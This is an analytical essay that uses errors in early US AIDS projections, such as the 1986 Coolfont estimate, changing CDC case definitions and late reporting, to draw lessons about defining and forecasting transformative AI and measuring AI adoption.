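# What errors in early AIDS projections teach about forecasting transformative AI

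## The AIDS epidemic, advanced AI and what a forecast of each must predict

AIDS (acquired immunodeficiency syndrome) is the late stage of infection with the human immunodeficiency virus (HIV). The virus slowly destroys cells the immune system depends on, and after some years the patient develops infections and cancers that a healthy body would fight off. The disease was first described in 1981. By the mid-1980s governments needed to know how many patients to expect, and epidemiologists and statisticians began to project the epidemic's course. The best-known early attempt was the Coolfont projection of June 1986, in which the US Public Health Service expected 270,000 American AIDS cases by the end of 1991. Some projections made over the next two decades were far too high and others far too low.

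People who forecast artificial intelligence now have a similar job. AI is growing fast, the record is short, and the people who request forecasts want them early enough to act on. Whether AI forecasters are prone to repeat the AIDS forecasters' mistakes depends on how alike the two problems are, and judging that requires some background on both.

### The course of the epidemic

On 5 June 1981, *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (Gottlieb, Schanker and colleagues, 1981), a report in the weekly bulletin of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), described five young men in Los Angeles with a lung infection that doctors rarely saw except in patients whose immune systems had already failed. Two of the five had died. The CDC soon wrote a case definition and set up national reporting. *Reflections on 30 Years of AIDS* (De Cock, Jaffe and Curran, 2011) recounts that French scientists discovered the virus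 in 1983, and by 1984 researchers had identified it as the cause.

The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), next licensed the first blood test for antibodies to the virus, on 4 March 1985 (FDA, 2018). The test went to the country's 2,300 blood banks and plasma centres. Until then, doctors could recognise AIDS, but nobody could identify an infected person who still felt well. The FDA approved the first drug, zidovudine (AZT), in March 1987. Combination therapy, which uses several drugs and suppresses the virus for decades, arrived in late 1995 and became standard care in 1996.

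The US AIDS epidemic rose and fell steeply. *Thirty Years of HIV in the United States* (Torian, Frye and colleagues, 2011) puts new AIDS diagnoses at 318 in 1981 and 75,457 in 1992, the peak year. Deaths peaked at 50,628 in 1995 and fell by 63% over the next three years.

### Three ways of counting, and a ten-year delay

Epidemiologists distinguish three counts. Incidence is the number of new events in a period, prevalence is the number of people affected at one moment, and the cumulative count is the number affected up to a date. Each can refer to infections or to AIDS cases, so "the size of the epidemic" could mean any of six numbers.

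In a hypothetical town, 10 people catch the virus in year 1, 20 in year 2 and 40 in year 3, after which transmission stops. Everyone falls ill exactly ten years after infection and dies one year later. At the end of year 3, the incidence of infection is 40 a year, and the cumulative count and prevalence are both 70 because nobody has died. There have been no AIDS cases. By the end of year 12, the incidence of infection is zero and the cumulative count is still 70, but prevalence has dropped to 60 because the ten people who fell ill in year 11 have died. There are 20 new AIDS cases in year 12, double the year before. A forecaster who has only the case reports and assumes that cases will keep doubling will correctly predict 40 for year 13, but will predict 80 for year 14, when there will be none.

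The incubation period, the time from infection to a diagnosis of AIDS, produces this effect. Without treatment its median was about ten years, so the cases doctors reported in a given year came mostly from infections several years old. The American figures follow the same pattern as the town's, though less sharply. *Estimated Annual Number of HIV Infections* (Bosh, Hall and colleagues, 2021) estimates that new infections rose from 20,000 in 1981 to a peak of 130,400 a year in 1984 and 1985, then dropped to about 84,000 a year for the rest of the decade. The model averages over two to four years, so the exact year of the peak is uncertain. Even so, infections had probably peaked before the Public Health Service issued the Coolfont projection, and diagnoses kept rising for about six more years.

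By late 1985 doctors had diagnosed nearly 16,500 people with AIDS. Chen, Rhodes and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Undiagnosed HIV Infection Among Persons Aged ≥13 Years*, later estimated that about 420,000 people were living with HIV that year, roughly 25 for every AIDS diagnosis by then, and that 88% of them had not been diagnosed with HIV or AIDS. Wider testing shortened the delay between infection and diagnosis but did not remove it. Hall, Song and colleagues (2017), in *HIV Trends in the United States*, caution that even a new HIV diagnosis may reflect an infection from years earlier. After 1996 AIDS cases tracked infections even less closely, because antiretroviral drugs kept infected people from developing AIDS. Schneider, Glynn and colleagues (2006), in *Epidemiology of HIV/AIDS*, concluded that AIDS counts were no longer a reliable guide to the trend in infections.

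### What AI forecasters are trying to predict

The usual target of long-range AI forecasts is "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky defined the term in 2016, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, as future AI that brings on a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker about to make AI risk a priority, and wanted a more inclusive term than artificial general intelligence (a machine with roughly the range of abilities of a person) or superintelligence (one far beyond any person). As contributors to the *Transformative AI* entry on the LessWrong forum point out, the two older terms refer to what a machine can do, while "transformative" refers to its effect on the world.

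This makes the target important but hard to define. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared existing definitions and found it far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. It may also be possible to apply that definition only long after the change has happened. In 2021 Karnofsky used a narrower idea, AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which again defines the target by what AI can do. So two forecasters who both give a date for transformative AI may be dating different events, possibly years apart.

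The question can be split into capability (what AI systems can do), diffusion (how widely people use them) and impact (what that use changes). A system capable of doing all of a law firm's research would have no impact if no law firm used it.

Capability is the easiest to measure. One common metric is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, with length defined as the time skilled people need. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), Rein, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, described how well an exponential curve fits the growth of time horizons over about five years. The newsletter Understanding AI gives time horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Measuring diffusion and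 impact requires other data, such as surveys of firms, payrolls and national accounts.

AI forecasters use four main methods. Some extrapolate trends, such as the one for time horizons. Some model the computing power, training data and money that go into AI, often using the human brain as a point of comparison. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, treats these first two methods as the common approaches. Others collect judgements from surveys of researchers or panels of experienced forecasters. The rest use economic models to ask, for example, whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) reviewed this approach among several others.

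### Epidemics as an argument about AI

People in AI already draw analogies to epidemics, but to Covid-19 rather than AIDS. Karnofsky pointed out that in January 2020, when there were few cases and no general sense of emergency, anyone who extrapolated the growth in case counts could foresee closed schools and full hospitals. He hoped to find underlying trends that would give similar warning of transformative AI. In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, likened talk of an AI bubble to early reactions to Covid-19, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asked readers to think back to February 2020 and said that something much bigger was under way.

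Covid-19 is a favorable example for forecasting from an early exponential. People fell ill within days of catching it, so the case count followed infections closely, and those who extended the curve in early 2020 turned out to be right. AIDS cases lagged infections by years, and people who extended curves were sometimes badly wrong. The Covid example shows that a forecast from an early exponential can succeed, but estimating how often it does also requires epidemics where it failed.

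The table sets out what in AI corresponds most closely to the main parts of the AIDS forecaster's problem.

| In the AIDS epidemic | Nearest counterpart in AI | A difference between them |
|---|---|---|
| HIV infection | A person or firm starts to use AI for some task | Most infected people in 1985 did not know it; adopters usually do |
| AIDS case | A measurable effect, such as a lost job or a rise in output | Doctors had a written definition of a case; blaming AI for a lost job takes a judgement |
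| Incubation period | The delay between adoption and a measurable effect | Biology fixed the first within limits; managers, laws and habits set the second |
| Reporting system | Capability tests, surveys of use, company accounts, official statistics | Doctors reported to one national system; AI data come from many bodies that count different things |
| Behaviour change | Laws, company rules, retraining, changes in developers' spending | Safer behaviour reduced infections; responses to AI can speed its spread or slow it |

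### Where the comparison is weak

Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects to comparing AI with Covid because Covid was biological and spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement cycles and liability rules. The objection has less force against a comparison with AIDS, because institutions did much to shape that epidemic. Blood banks screened donors, regulators approved drugs, and community groups taught prevention. Four other differences between AIDS and AI would remain even if Pavón's did not.

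The table has no row for the virus itself because its counterpart, the AI system, changes as it spreads. HIV mutates, and some strains resist drugs, but the ways it passed between people and the course of untreated illness stayed much the same from year to year. Epidemiologists could therefore measure the incubation period in one group of patients and apply it to another. A firm that started with the best AI model of December 2024 and kept up to date would fourteen months later have had a model with a time horizon 18 times as long. Any evidence from the firm's first months about the effects of AI would have come from a model it no longer used.

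Another difference is that people try to avoid HIV but pay for AI. A frightening forecast of an epidemic, if people believe it, tends to reduce the number it predicts. A frightening forecast about AI may instead increase adoption. Shumer, for example, advised worried readers to take out a $20-a-month subscription and practise for an hour a day. But fear can also lead to laws that slow adoption, so it is unclear in advance whether such a forecast will raise or lower adoption overall. This puts AI forecasters in a harder position than the AIDS forecasters were in.

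AI progress depends on investment in a way that the spread of HIV did not, so the trend in AI capability could change if investment did. The closer parallel from the AIDS years is the search for a vaccine, another technology that people were paying to develop. In 1984 the US Secretary of Health and Human Services predicted a vaccine within two years, but there was still no effective one when De Cock and colleagues wrote in 2011. One failed prediction is weak evidence about technology forecasts in general, but it shows that the epidemic called for two kinds of forecast, one of spread and one of invention. AI forecasters have to predict both the invention and the spread of the same technology at once.

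Finally, an epidemic has a population at risk that forecasters can try to count. Bosh and colleagues attribute 70% of new American infections in 2019 to men who have sex with men, a group they put at about 2% of the population. Estimates of the size of such groups were poor in the 1980s, but the groups were finite, and an infection curve has to flatten as fewer people remain to be infected. The spread of AI is similarly limited by the number of people and firms that could use it. Nobody knows where a limit on AI capability would be, or whether progress would slow before reaching it.

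The AIDS forecasters could also eventually check their projections against tens of thousands of new cases a year, whereas transformative AI, on the 2016 definition, arrives only once. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that questions about the distant future give forecasters few chances to predict, check and improve, and that some of the most important ones are answered too late to matter. In the meantime, forecasters can test themselves on substitutes such as time horizons or numbers of users, though Sempere adds that these have their own problems.

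## Deciding what is to be counted

Whether the Public Health Service's Coolfont projection was right depends on which count of AIDS cases it is compared with. It was 31% higher than the CDC's tally of reports on the last day of 1991, but 4% lower than the CDC's estimate a year later. The two CDC figures differ because they counted different things, and both were sound.

An Institute of Medicine committee reviewed the projection within months. In *The Future Course of the Epidemic and Available National Resources* (1986), the committee stated it as a cumulative total of more than 270,000 American cases by the end of 1991, more than 74,000 of them in 1991.

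### Scoring the 270,000

Health departments had reported 206,392 AIDS cases by 31 December 1991, according to the CDC's *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*. That count left out people who had been diagnosed but whose reports had not yet reached the CDC.

Karon, Buehler and colleagues (1992), in *Projections of the Number of Persons Diagnosed with AIDS*, allowed for late reports. They expected the CDC eventually to receive reports on 40,300 people diagnosed in 1989, 43,700 in 1990 and 49,000 in 1991. For the years through 1988 they gave only a total of 122,000, which includes people who would never be reported. They assumed that 85% of diagnoses reach the CDC, so about 103,700 of the 122,000 would be reported. That brings the total of reported diagnoses through 1991 to roughly 237,000.

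Adding diagnoses never reported to the CDC raised the yearly figures to 48,000, 52,000 and 58,000. Together with the 122,000, they total 280,000, slightly more than Coolfont predicted. Karon and colleagues assumed that 85% of diagnoses were reported, for consistency with earlier projections, but studies had found rates of 85% to 90%. At 90%, the total would be about 263,000, and the Coolfont prediction would be 3% too high instead of 4% too low.

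In CDC's *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* for December 1999, the yearly diagnoses through 1991 add up to yet another number, 260,997 (256,683 adults and adolescents and 4,314 children).

| People counted, through 31 December 1991 | Number | 270,000 divided by it | Coolfont's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reported by that day | 206,392 | 1.31 | 31% too high |
| Diagnosed, and reported then or later (1992 estimate) | 237,000 | 1.14 | 14% too high |
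| Diagnosed, whether or not ever reported (1992 estimate) | 280,000 | 0.96 | 4% too low |
| Diagnosed, as tabulated in December 1999 | 260,997 | 1.03 | 3% too high |

The 237,000 figure comes closest to measuring what the Public Health Service forecast. Its statisticians had extended the trend in cases reported through May 1986, which could be used to forecast only reported cases. The 280,000 figure includes some 43,000 people of a kind their data never covered. The 1999 table includes people who would not have counted as AIDS cases in 1986, because the CDC had since widened the definition.

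The cumulative total also makes the error look smaller than it was. Coolfont forecast 270,000 cases through 1991, including 74,000 in 1991 itself, which leaves about 196,000 through 1990. About 188,000 diagnoses were reported for those years, so the forecast was only 4% too high up to that point. For 1991 alone, 49,000 diagnoses were reported, so the forecast of 74,000 was 51% too high. Including unreported diagnoses raises the 1991 count only to 58,000. A hospital administrator planning for new patients in 1991 needed the annual number.

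### What counted as a case of AIDS

Doctors began counting AIDS before anyone knew its cause. The CDC's original definition therefore listed particular infections and cancers, required doctors to confirm them by reliable methods, and excluded patients who had another known reason for immune failure. The CDC's 1985 revision was in force at the time of Coolfont. The Institute of Medicine committee thought the criteria "undoubtedly too restrictive to include all serious manifestations of HIV infection". It warned that projections from the trend would be wrong if the mix of illnesses changed.

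The first change was to the definition of AIDS, which the CDC (1987) revised in August 1987 to use the new blood test for HIV. For patients with laboratory evidence of HIV, the revision added dementia caused by the virus, a wasting syndrome of severe weight loss with chronic diarrhoea or fever, and further infections such as tuberculosis outside the lungs. It also accepted some diagnoses made from clinical signs without laboratory confirmation. Doctors diagnosed 10% to 15% of patients with the listed diseases this way, and the old rules had excluded those patients.

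The revision widened the count by different amounts in different places, depending on how often doctors used the antibody test. About a third of American AIDS patients came from New York City and San Francisco, where fewer than 7% of recent case reports included an antibody result, compared with more than 60% elsewhere.

The next revision, which took effect on 1 January 1993, was larger. The CDC had every state count any HIV-infected adult or adolescent with fewer than 200 CD4 cells (the immune cells that the virus destroys) per microlitre of blood. It also added infected people with tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia or invasive cervical cancer. Someone who felt well could now be counted as an AIDS case on laboratory results alone. While the change was still a proposal, the CDC estimated that about 125,000 people had CD4 counts that low but no AIDS-defining illness. About 206,000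 AIDS cases had been reported in total by then.

Karon and colleagues predicted that the wider definition would raise the number of cases reported in 1993 by about 75% over what the old one would have produced. Reports rose 125%, from 47,572 in 1992 to 106,949 in 1993. The first percentage is measured against the 1993 count expected under the old definition and the second against the 1992 count, but this cannot explain the gap, because Karon and colleagues expected diagnoses under the old definition to grow by at most a few per cent a year. The CDC had underestimated how much its new definition would increase reported cases.

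Doctors also reported people who had met the new criteria before 1993, and the CDC entered them under the year of diagnosis, so the new definition raised the counts for earlier years as well as for 1993. The table below is calculated from the CDC's *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* for December 1993, which sorts cases by the definition they met.

| Year of diagnosis | Definition in force in 1986 | With the 1987 additions | With the 1993 additions |
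|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 29,245 | 43,114 | 46,102 |
| 1991 | 30,892 | 47,400 | 54,766 |
| 1992 | 29,717 | 47,898 | 67,562 |
| Change, 1991 to 1992 | −4% | +1% | +23% |

Depending on the definition, a forecaster could have found that the epidemic in the same country over the same years was shrinking, flat or growing by almost a quarter a year. The 1992 figures under the older definitions are too low, partly because reports for that year were still arriving. In addition, once a low blood count was enough for a diagnosis, doctors reported some patients before they had developed an illness on the older lists. Even so, much of the growth in the widest count came from the new criteria, which also contributed to the steep rise in diagnoses to their 1992 peak.

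The same breakdown allows a stricter test of the Coolfont forecast. Of the people diagnosed through 1991, 235,316 met the 1986 or 1987 definition, almost exactly the number that Karon and colleagues had expected the CDC to receive. Only 175,385 met the definition in force when the Public Health Service made its forecast, and by that count 270,000 was 54% too high. This overstates the error, because after 1987 doctors no longer had to confirm many diagnoses in a laboratory, so some patients who would have qualified under the old rules appear only under the new ones. The true error under the 1986 definition was therefore less than 54%, but probably more than 14%. The forecast closely matched the 1999 table partly because the table included people the forecast was not meant to cover.

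### Dates for advanced AI under different definitions

No agency defines AGI or transformative AI the way the CDC defined AIDS, so each forecaster chooses a definition. The best evidence of how much that choice changes the forecast date comes from asking the same people about several milestones, because the gaps between dates then cannot be due to disagreement between people.

The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, together with superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting). In the survey of April and May 2026 that it describes in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI had to be a commercially available system that met two conditions:

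- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how well people did the work in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Both groups' median estimate was an 80% chance that it would. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They put the 75% point at 2065, which implies about a 60% chance by then, so the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not falls between 2050 and 2065.

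The question also asks when more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. That adds a delay while the panel recognizes AGI, much as AIDS reports lagged behind diagnoses.

In the same survey, the panel also forecast a narrower milestone, an AI system that completes software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success on METR's time horizon measure. The median expert expected it by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts' median dates for the two milestones are twenty years apart, and a writer could accurately quote either one as "when experts expect powerful AI."

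Much of that gap comes from the wording of the AGI definition. Because the system must excel in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, a single occupation in which it fell short could delay the date for years after it had mastered the rest. A footnote to the institute's summary instead describes AGI as a system that beats the *top* human performance on the *vast majority* of non-physical work tasks. This description requires higher performance but allows some exceptions, so the two might not give the same year.

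For transformative AI, the survey offers a rougher measure. Panellists judged how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. On average the experts put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. From these answers, a forecaster applying Karnofsky's definition would get a 35% chance by 2040 with the bar set at agriculture, or 70% with it set at electricity.

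Other forecasters in 2026 used different definitions. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the group behind the AI Futures Model, forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so valuable to the leading AI company that it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition concerns one occupation at one company, so it could be met long before the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI.

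FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, tracked how several researchers' forecast dates had moved over time. It compared them using a single definition, the point at which most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer, and admitted that for some of the researchers this was "a bit of a stretch". The comparison can still show whether each person's date is moving closer or further away, but it is weaker evidence of how much they disagree, because part of the gap between two people's dates may come from different definitions.

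### A reworded question about AI use

A measure of how widely businesses use AI has already had a break like the 1993 one in AIDS case counts. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". On 17 November 2025, it began asking about use in any business function.

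The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that measured use rose from about 10% of firms to 17% when the survey question changed. It attributes the jump to uses the old question had missed, such as marketing, administration and finance. Earlier growth supports this explanation. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculates that use under the old wording grew by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to a little under 10%. At that pace it would have reached about 11% by December, but the published figure for the end of the year was about 18%. A forecaster who had predicted 11% would have looked badly wrong without having misjudged anything about AI.

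The jump also differed between industries. Allen found that measured use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where far fewer firms had said yes to the old question. A single multiplier therefore would not make the old figures comparable with the new ones. The 1987 AIDS revision had the same problem because its effect varied with local testing.

The new wording has not settled how many firms use AI. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. In Europe, use for any purpose is on average five times as common as use in production. From that ratio, the St. Louis Fed economists estimated that 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. Later that year, the new American question produced a figure half as large. The economists suspect that more firms say yes to a list of specific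 technologies than to a single general question. The share measured with the new question then stayed between 17% and 20% until early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Surveys that count workers rather than firms give much higher figures for AI use. Allen compares the Census figure of 18% with two surveys from November 2025, one in which 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work and another in which 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Most of the gap arises because about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of the workforce. A forecast that "half of American business will use AI by 2027" might already have been true when it was made, or might be far off, depending on whether firms or workers are counted.

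### Writing a target that survives redefinition

A forecaster cannot stop an agency from changing its definitions, but can word the target so that a change does not determine the forecast's score. Coolfont's "cases of AIDS by the end of 1991" did not specify which definition applied, whether cases counted by date of diagnosis or of report, or when the count would be final. A more precise target would have been the number of people in the United States diagnosed by 31 December 1991 with an illness that meets the CDC's June 1986 definition of AIDS, as reported to the CDC by 31 December 1993. This wording would have removed most of the disagreement between the counts.

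Keeping the definition fixed does not solve everything, because medical practice changes. Once doctors no longer needed laboratory confirmation, they sought it less often, so some patients who would once have met the old definition no longer did. Karon and colleagues handled an expected change better by projecting cases under the 1987 definition and separately forecasting how many the 1993 definition would add. The second forecast was much too low, but because it was separate, the error did not affect the first.

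A target for AI adoption can work in the same way. It might be the share of US firms, each counted once, that answer yes to the Census Bureau's AI question as worded in November 2025, averaged over the surveys of December 2027. The forecaster should also say in advance what happens to the forecast if the Bureau rewords the question again. Cancelling it is one option, but if the Bureau asks both versions for a few months, it is better to convert the new figures to the old wording, industry by industry. Without such an overlap, nobody can repair the series afterwards. The CDC could check a patient's records to see which definition the illness had met, but it is too late to ask a firm that answered no in 2024 whether its marketing department was using a chatbot.

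The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI uses human performance in 2025 as its standard, which is its most useful safeguard. Without that fixed date, the standard would rise each year as professionals did better work with AI's help. The panel decides the outcome by vote, so the question does not depend on a test that may become obsolete, but the meaning of AGI can drift with the panellists' opinions.

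An exact target may not be the one that matters. A government that wants to know when to prepare for mass unemployment has little interest in the year in which AI masters the last occupation on a list. A looser definition would not help it much, because forecasters would then answer different questions without knowing it. It is better to forecast several exact milestones and argue separately about how each one affects jobs. When a milestone is near, forecasters can learn within weeks that they were too slow. In the 2026 survey, the panel expected the end-of-year time horizon at 80% success to be between three and four hours, and METR measured one of just over three hours before the survey had closed. With only a question about 2050, forecasters would get no such feedback for decades.

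## Correcting data that are late, incomplete or unrepresentative

Even a precisely worded forecast has to start from records of what has already happened. Reports of AIDS cases reached the CDC months or years after diagnosis, and some never did. Figures for HIV infection came from tests of people who were unlike the rest of the population. Statisticians knew about these problems and made corrections, most of them reasonable, but one that was reasonable in itself pushed a national forecast further from the truth.

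### Diagnoses that had not arrived yet

In their 1992 projections, Karon and colleagues estimated that for most groups of patients about 50% of AIDS cases reached the CDC within three months of diagnosis, 75% within a year and 90% within two years. The most recent months in the national count were therefore the least complete.

The table covers two hypothetical countries. In the first, doctors diagnose exactly 1,000 people every month, reports arrive with the same delays as American ones, and a statistician looks today at three past months. In the second, diagnoses are rising.

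| Month of diagnosis | Share of reports in by now | Steady country: diagnosed | Steady country: reported | Growing country: diagnosed | Growing country: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| One year ago | 75% | 1,000 | 750 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Three months ago | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 750 |

In the steady country, reports fall by 44% even though diagnoses are constant. In the growing country, diagnoses rise by half, but reports stay level for a year and then drop. To correct for this, we divide each month's reports by the share that should have arrived by now. For the newest month, that gives 500 / 0.5 = 1,000 diagnoses in the first country and 750 / 0.5 = 1,500 in the second, which are the true numbers.

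The American figures were less distorted, but the CDC still received only 5% more case reports in 1991 than in 1990, while Karon and colleagues estimated that diagnoses had risen by about 10%.

Every case report carried the dates of diagnosis and arrival, so statisticians could work out the delays from older cases. The correction works only if those delays stay the same. If doctors in the steady country get slower and only 40% of reports arrive within three months, the statistician divides 400 reports by 0.5, estimates 800 cases instead of 1,000, and wrongly concludes that cases fell by 20%. GAO (1989), the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found some lengthening of delays, which it attributed to "reporting fatigue". It also described how some San Francisco doctors threatened to stop reporting AIDS cases before a November 1988 vote on a proposal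 to make doctors report HIV test results. Reports temporarily fell by an estimated 10%, and dividing them by the usual share would have shown a false drop of the same size in new cases.

A more important case came in mid-1987, when the rapid growth in monthly AIDS diagnoses slowed, most clearly among gay and bisexual men who did not inject drugs. The slowdown could have been real, or doctors could have been reporting fewer cases or reporting them later. *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States*, by Karon, Dondero and colleagues, describes how 70 specialists debated the cause at a CDC workshop in Atlanta in the autumn of 1989. Death records that became available after the meeting gave no sign that reporting had become less complete. That left a real slowdown, caused by either fewer infections some years earlier or the first drug treatments. A forecaster who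 had attributed it to reporting would have kept expecting the earlier growth.

According to the CDC's statistical appendix to the workshop report, the agency also took the simple precaution of using only diagnoses up to June 1989, although it had reports up to September. This left out the most recent quarter, where the correction for late reports was largest. The correction was also least reliable there, because the share of cases reported within three months had changed over time, while the pattern of longer delays had hardly changed.

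### Models that outsiders cannot test yet

The counterpart in AI is the delay between a company having a model and outsiders being able to measure it. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions that the model had already helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. OpenAI then released the model to selected organisations first and to paying subscribers over the following days.

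This gap makes estimates of the current frontier too low, but it has little effect on forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. By the figures given earlier, the time horizon of the best public models grew 18-fold between December 2024 and February 2026. At that pace, a company whose best model is three months ahead of its public one has a model with nearly twice the time horizon. The public figure would therefore badly understate what AI can do today. Extending the public trend to predict when AI will reach a given time horizon would give a date that is wrong by only three months, while the forecasts differ by decades.

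As with AIDS reports, a changing delay distorts the trend more than a long but constant one. If companies hold models back for two months at the start of a year and six months at the end, the public frontier advances by only eight months' worth of progress in twelve months, and the trend looks a third slower than it is. If competition leads companies to shorten the delay, progress looks faster than it is.

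The correction for late AIDS reports cannot be applied to AI models, because it needs two dates for each case. A model's release date is public, but companies do not usually say when the model first reached the ability that outsiders later measured. A forecaster can date an ability from the earliest public evidence of it, such as a proved theorem, or can forecast only released models and state that limit. Neither approach accounts for models that a company never releases.

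Scores for recent AI models also change after publication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) later gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166, with GPT-6 Astra still ahead. This two-point revision was as large as the original gap between the two models. The most recent score in a trend therefore deserves the least weight, as does the CDC's newest quarter of data, even though headlines usually feature it.

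### Patients missing from the count

Late reports eventually arrive, but many people who died of HIV never appeared in the AIDS count at all. GAO made the most thorough attempt to find out how many. Three House subcommittee chairmen had asked it why the national forecasts differed so much. It found 13 forecasts, all based on the CDC's count of reported cases, and then examined the steps by which a sick person came to be counted.

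GAO found 13 problems with the data. Six left people out, two delayed their inclusion, two wrongly included people, and three came from breaks in the series, mostly the 1987 change of definition. Adding up the percentages for the separate problems would have been wrong, because they came from different studies with different denominators. GAO instead put the problems in sequence and applied each loss to what remained after the previous one.

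| Step | Loss or gain | Share of all fatal HIV illness captured |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with AIDS or another fatal HIV illness | | 100% |
| The illness was not on the CDC's list before the 1987 change | 15% of everyone | 85% |
| The doctor diagnosed it without the required laboratory test | 16% of the remainder | 71% |
| The doctor never reported it | 11% of the remainder | 63% |
| False diagnoses and people counted twice | 2.8% of reports, added back | 65% |

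The forecasters' data included about two thirds of the relevant people, so the count had to be multiplied by about 1.5 to get the full number. The CDC's 1988 forecast had multiplied by only 1.19.

Some of the inputs were based on little data. The 11% came from a study that compared death certificates with case reports in New York and three other cities. Most of the 15% came from a single study of drug users' deaths in New York. About half of the deaths that seemed to result from HIV had no AIDS diagnosis. GAO subtracted the share explained by other problems, which left 34%, and multiplied that by 27%, the share of national AIDS patients who were drug users, to get 9%. This assumes that drug users elsewhere were missed as often as those in New York, and that no one else was missed in this way.

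GAO's analysis is also slightly inconsistent. Two officials had guessed that doctors never diagnosed about 10% of AIDS patients, even at death. GAO left that guess out of its main calculation because nobody had measured it, but included it among the amounts it subtracted to reach the 9%. Without it, the 9% becomes 12% and the final share captured drops from 65% to about 63%.

Better support comes from a check that did not rely on doctors' case reports. CDC statisticians estimated how many American men aged 25 to 44, the group AIDS hit hardest, had died because of HIV. The AIDS reporting system had captured at least two thirds of those deaths in 1985 and 1986, and about three quarters in 1987. Most of the forecasts GAO reviewed used cases diagnosed before July 1987, and for those data a correction factor of about 1.5 was right or only a little too high.

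A single correction factor cannot fix errors in the record of who was ill, though. In a Californian study of death certificates, married men made up a third of the cases missing from the count, but only 6% of the men counted. Their doctors may have been more willing to conceal the diagnosis. The CDC's categories also obscured how the epidemic was changing. Its published heterosexual group combined people who had a partner known to be at risk with people born in countries where HIV spread mainly between men and women. Between 1982–83 and 1987–88, the first group grew from 1.0% to 3.6% of new cases and the second shrank from 4.2% to 1.0%. The total stayed between roughly 3% and 5%, so heterosexual spread looked stable even though transmission from partners at risk, mostly people who injected drugs, accounted for a growing share of new cases.

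### How a sound correction made a forecast worse

GAO used its estimate of the shortfall to produce what it called a "more realistic range" for 1991. It discarded forecasts with assumptions it found implausible, such as that nobody would become infected after the date of the forecast. It then raised each remaining forecast to allow for any problems the forecasters had not already dealt with. The Coolfont projection had allowed for late reports but not for missing ones, so the full factor applied, which raises it from 270,000 to 405,000. The adjusted forecasts ranged from 300,000 to 480,000.

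GAO's range covered everyone with AIDS or any other fatal illness due to HIV, so comparing it with AIDS cases alone is unfair. The totals for AIDS through 1991 given earlier, 237,000 reported cases and 280,000 diagnoses, are both below the bottom of the range. The CDC assumed in 1990 that reported cases made up 75% of all severe HIV illness. If that held through 1991, the number comparable with GAO's is 237,000 / 0.75, or about 316,000, which is inside the range but close to the bottom. On that assumption, the middle of the range was 23% too high and the top was 52% too high.

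The uncorrected Coolfont projection of 270,000 was 15% too low compared with 316,000. Correcting it to 405,000 made it 28% too high, which nearly doubled the size of the error.

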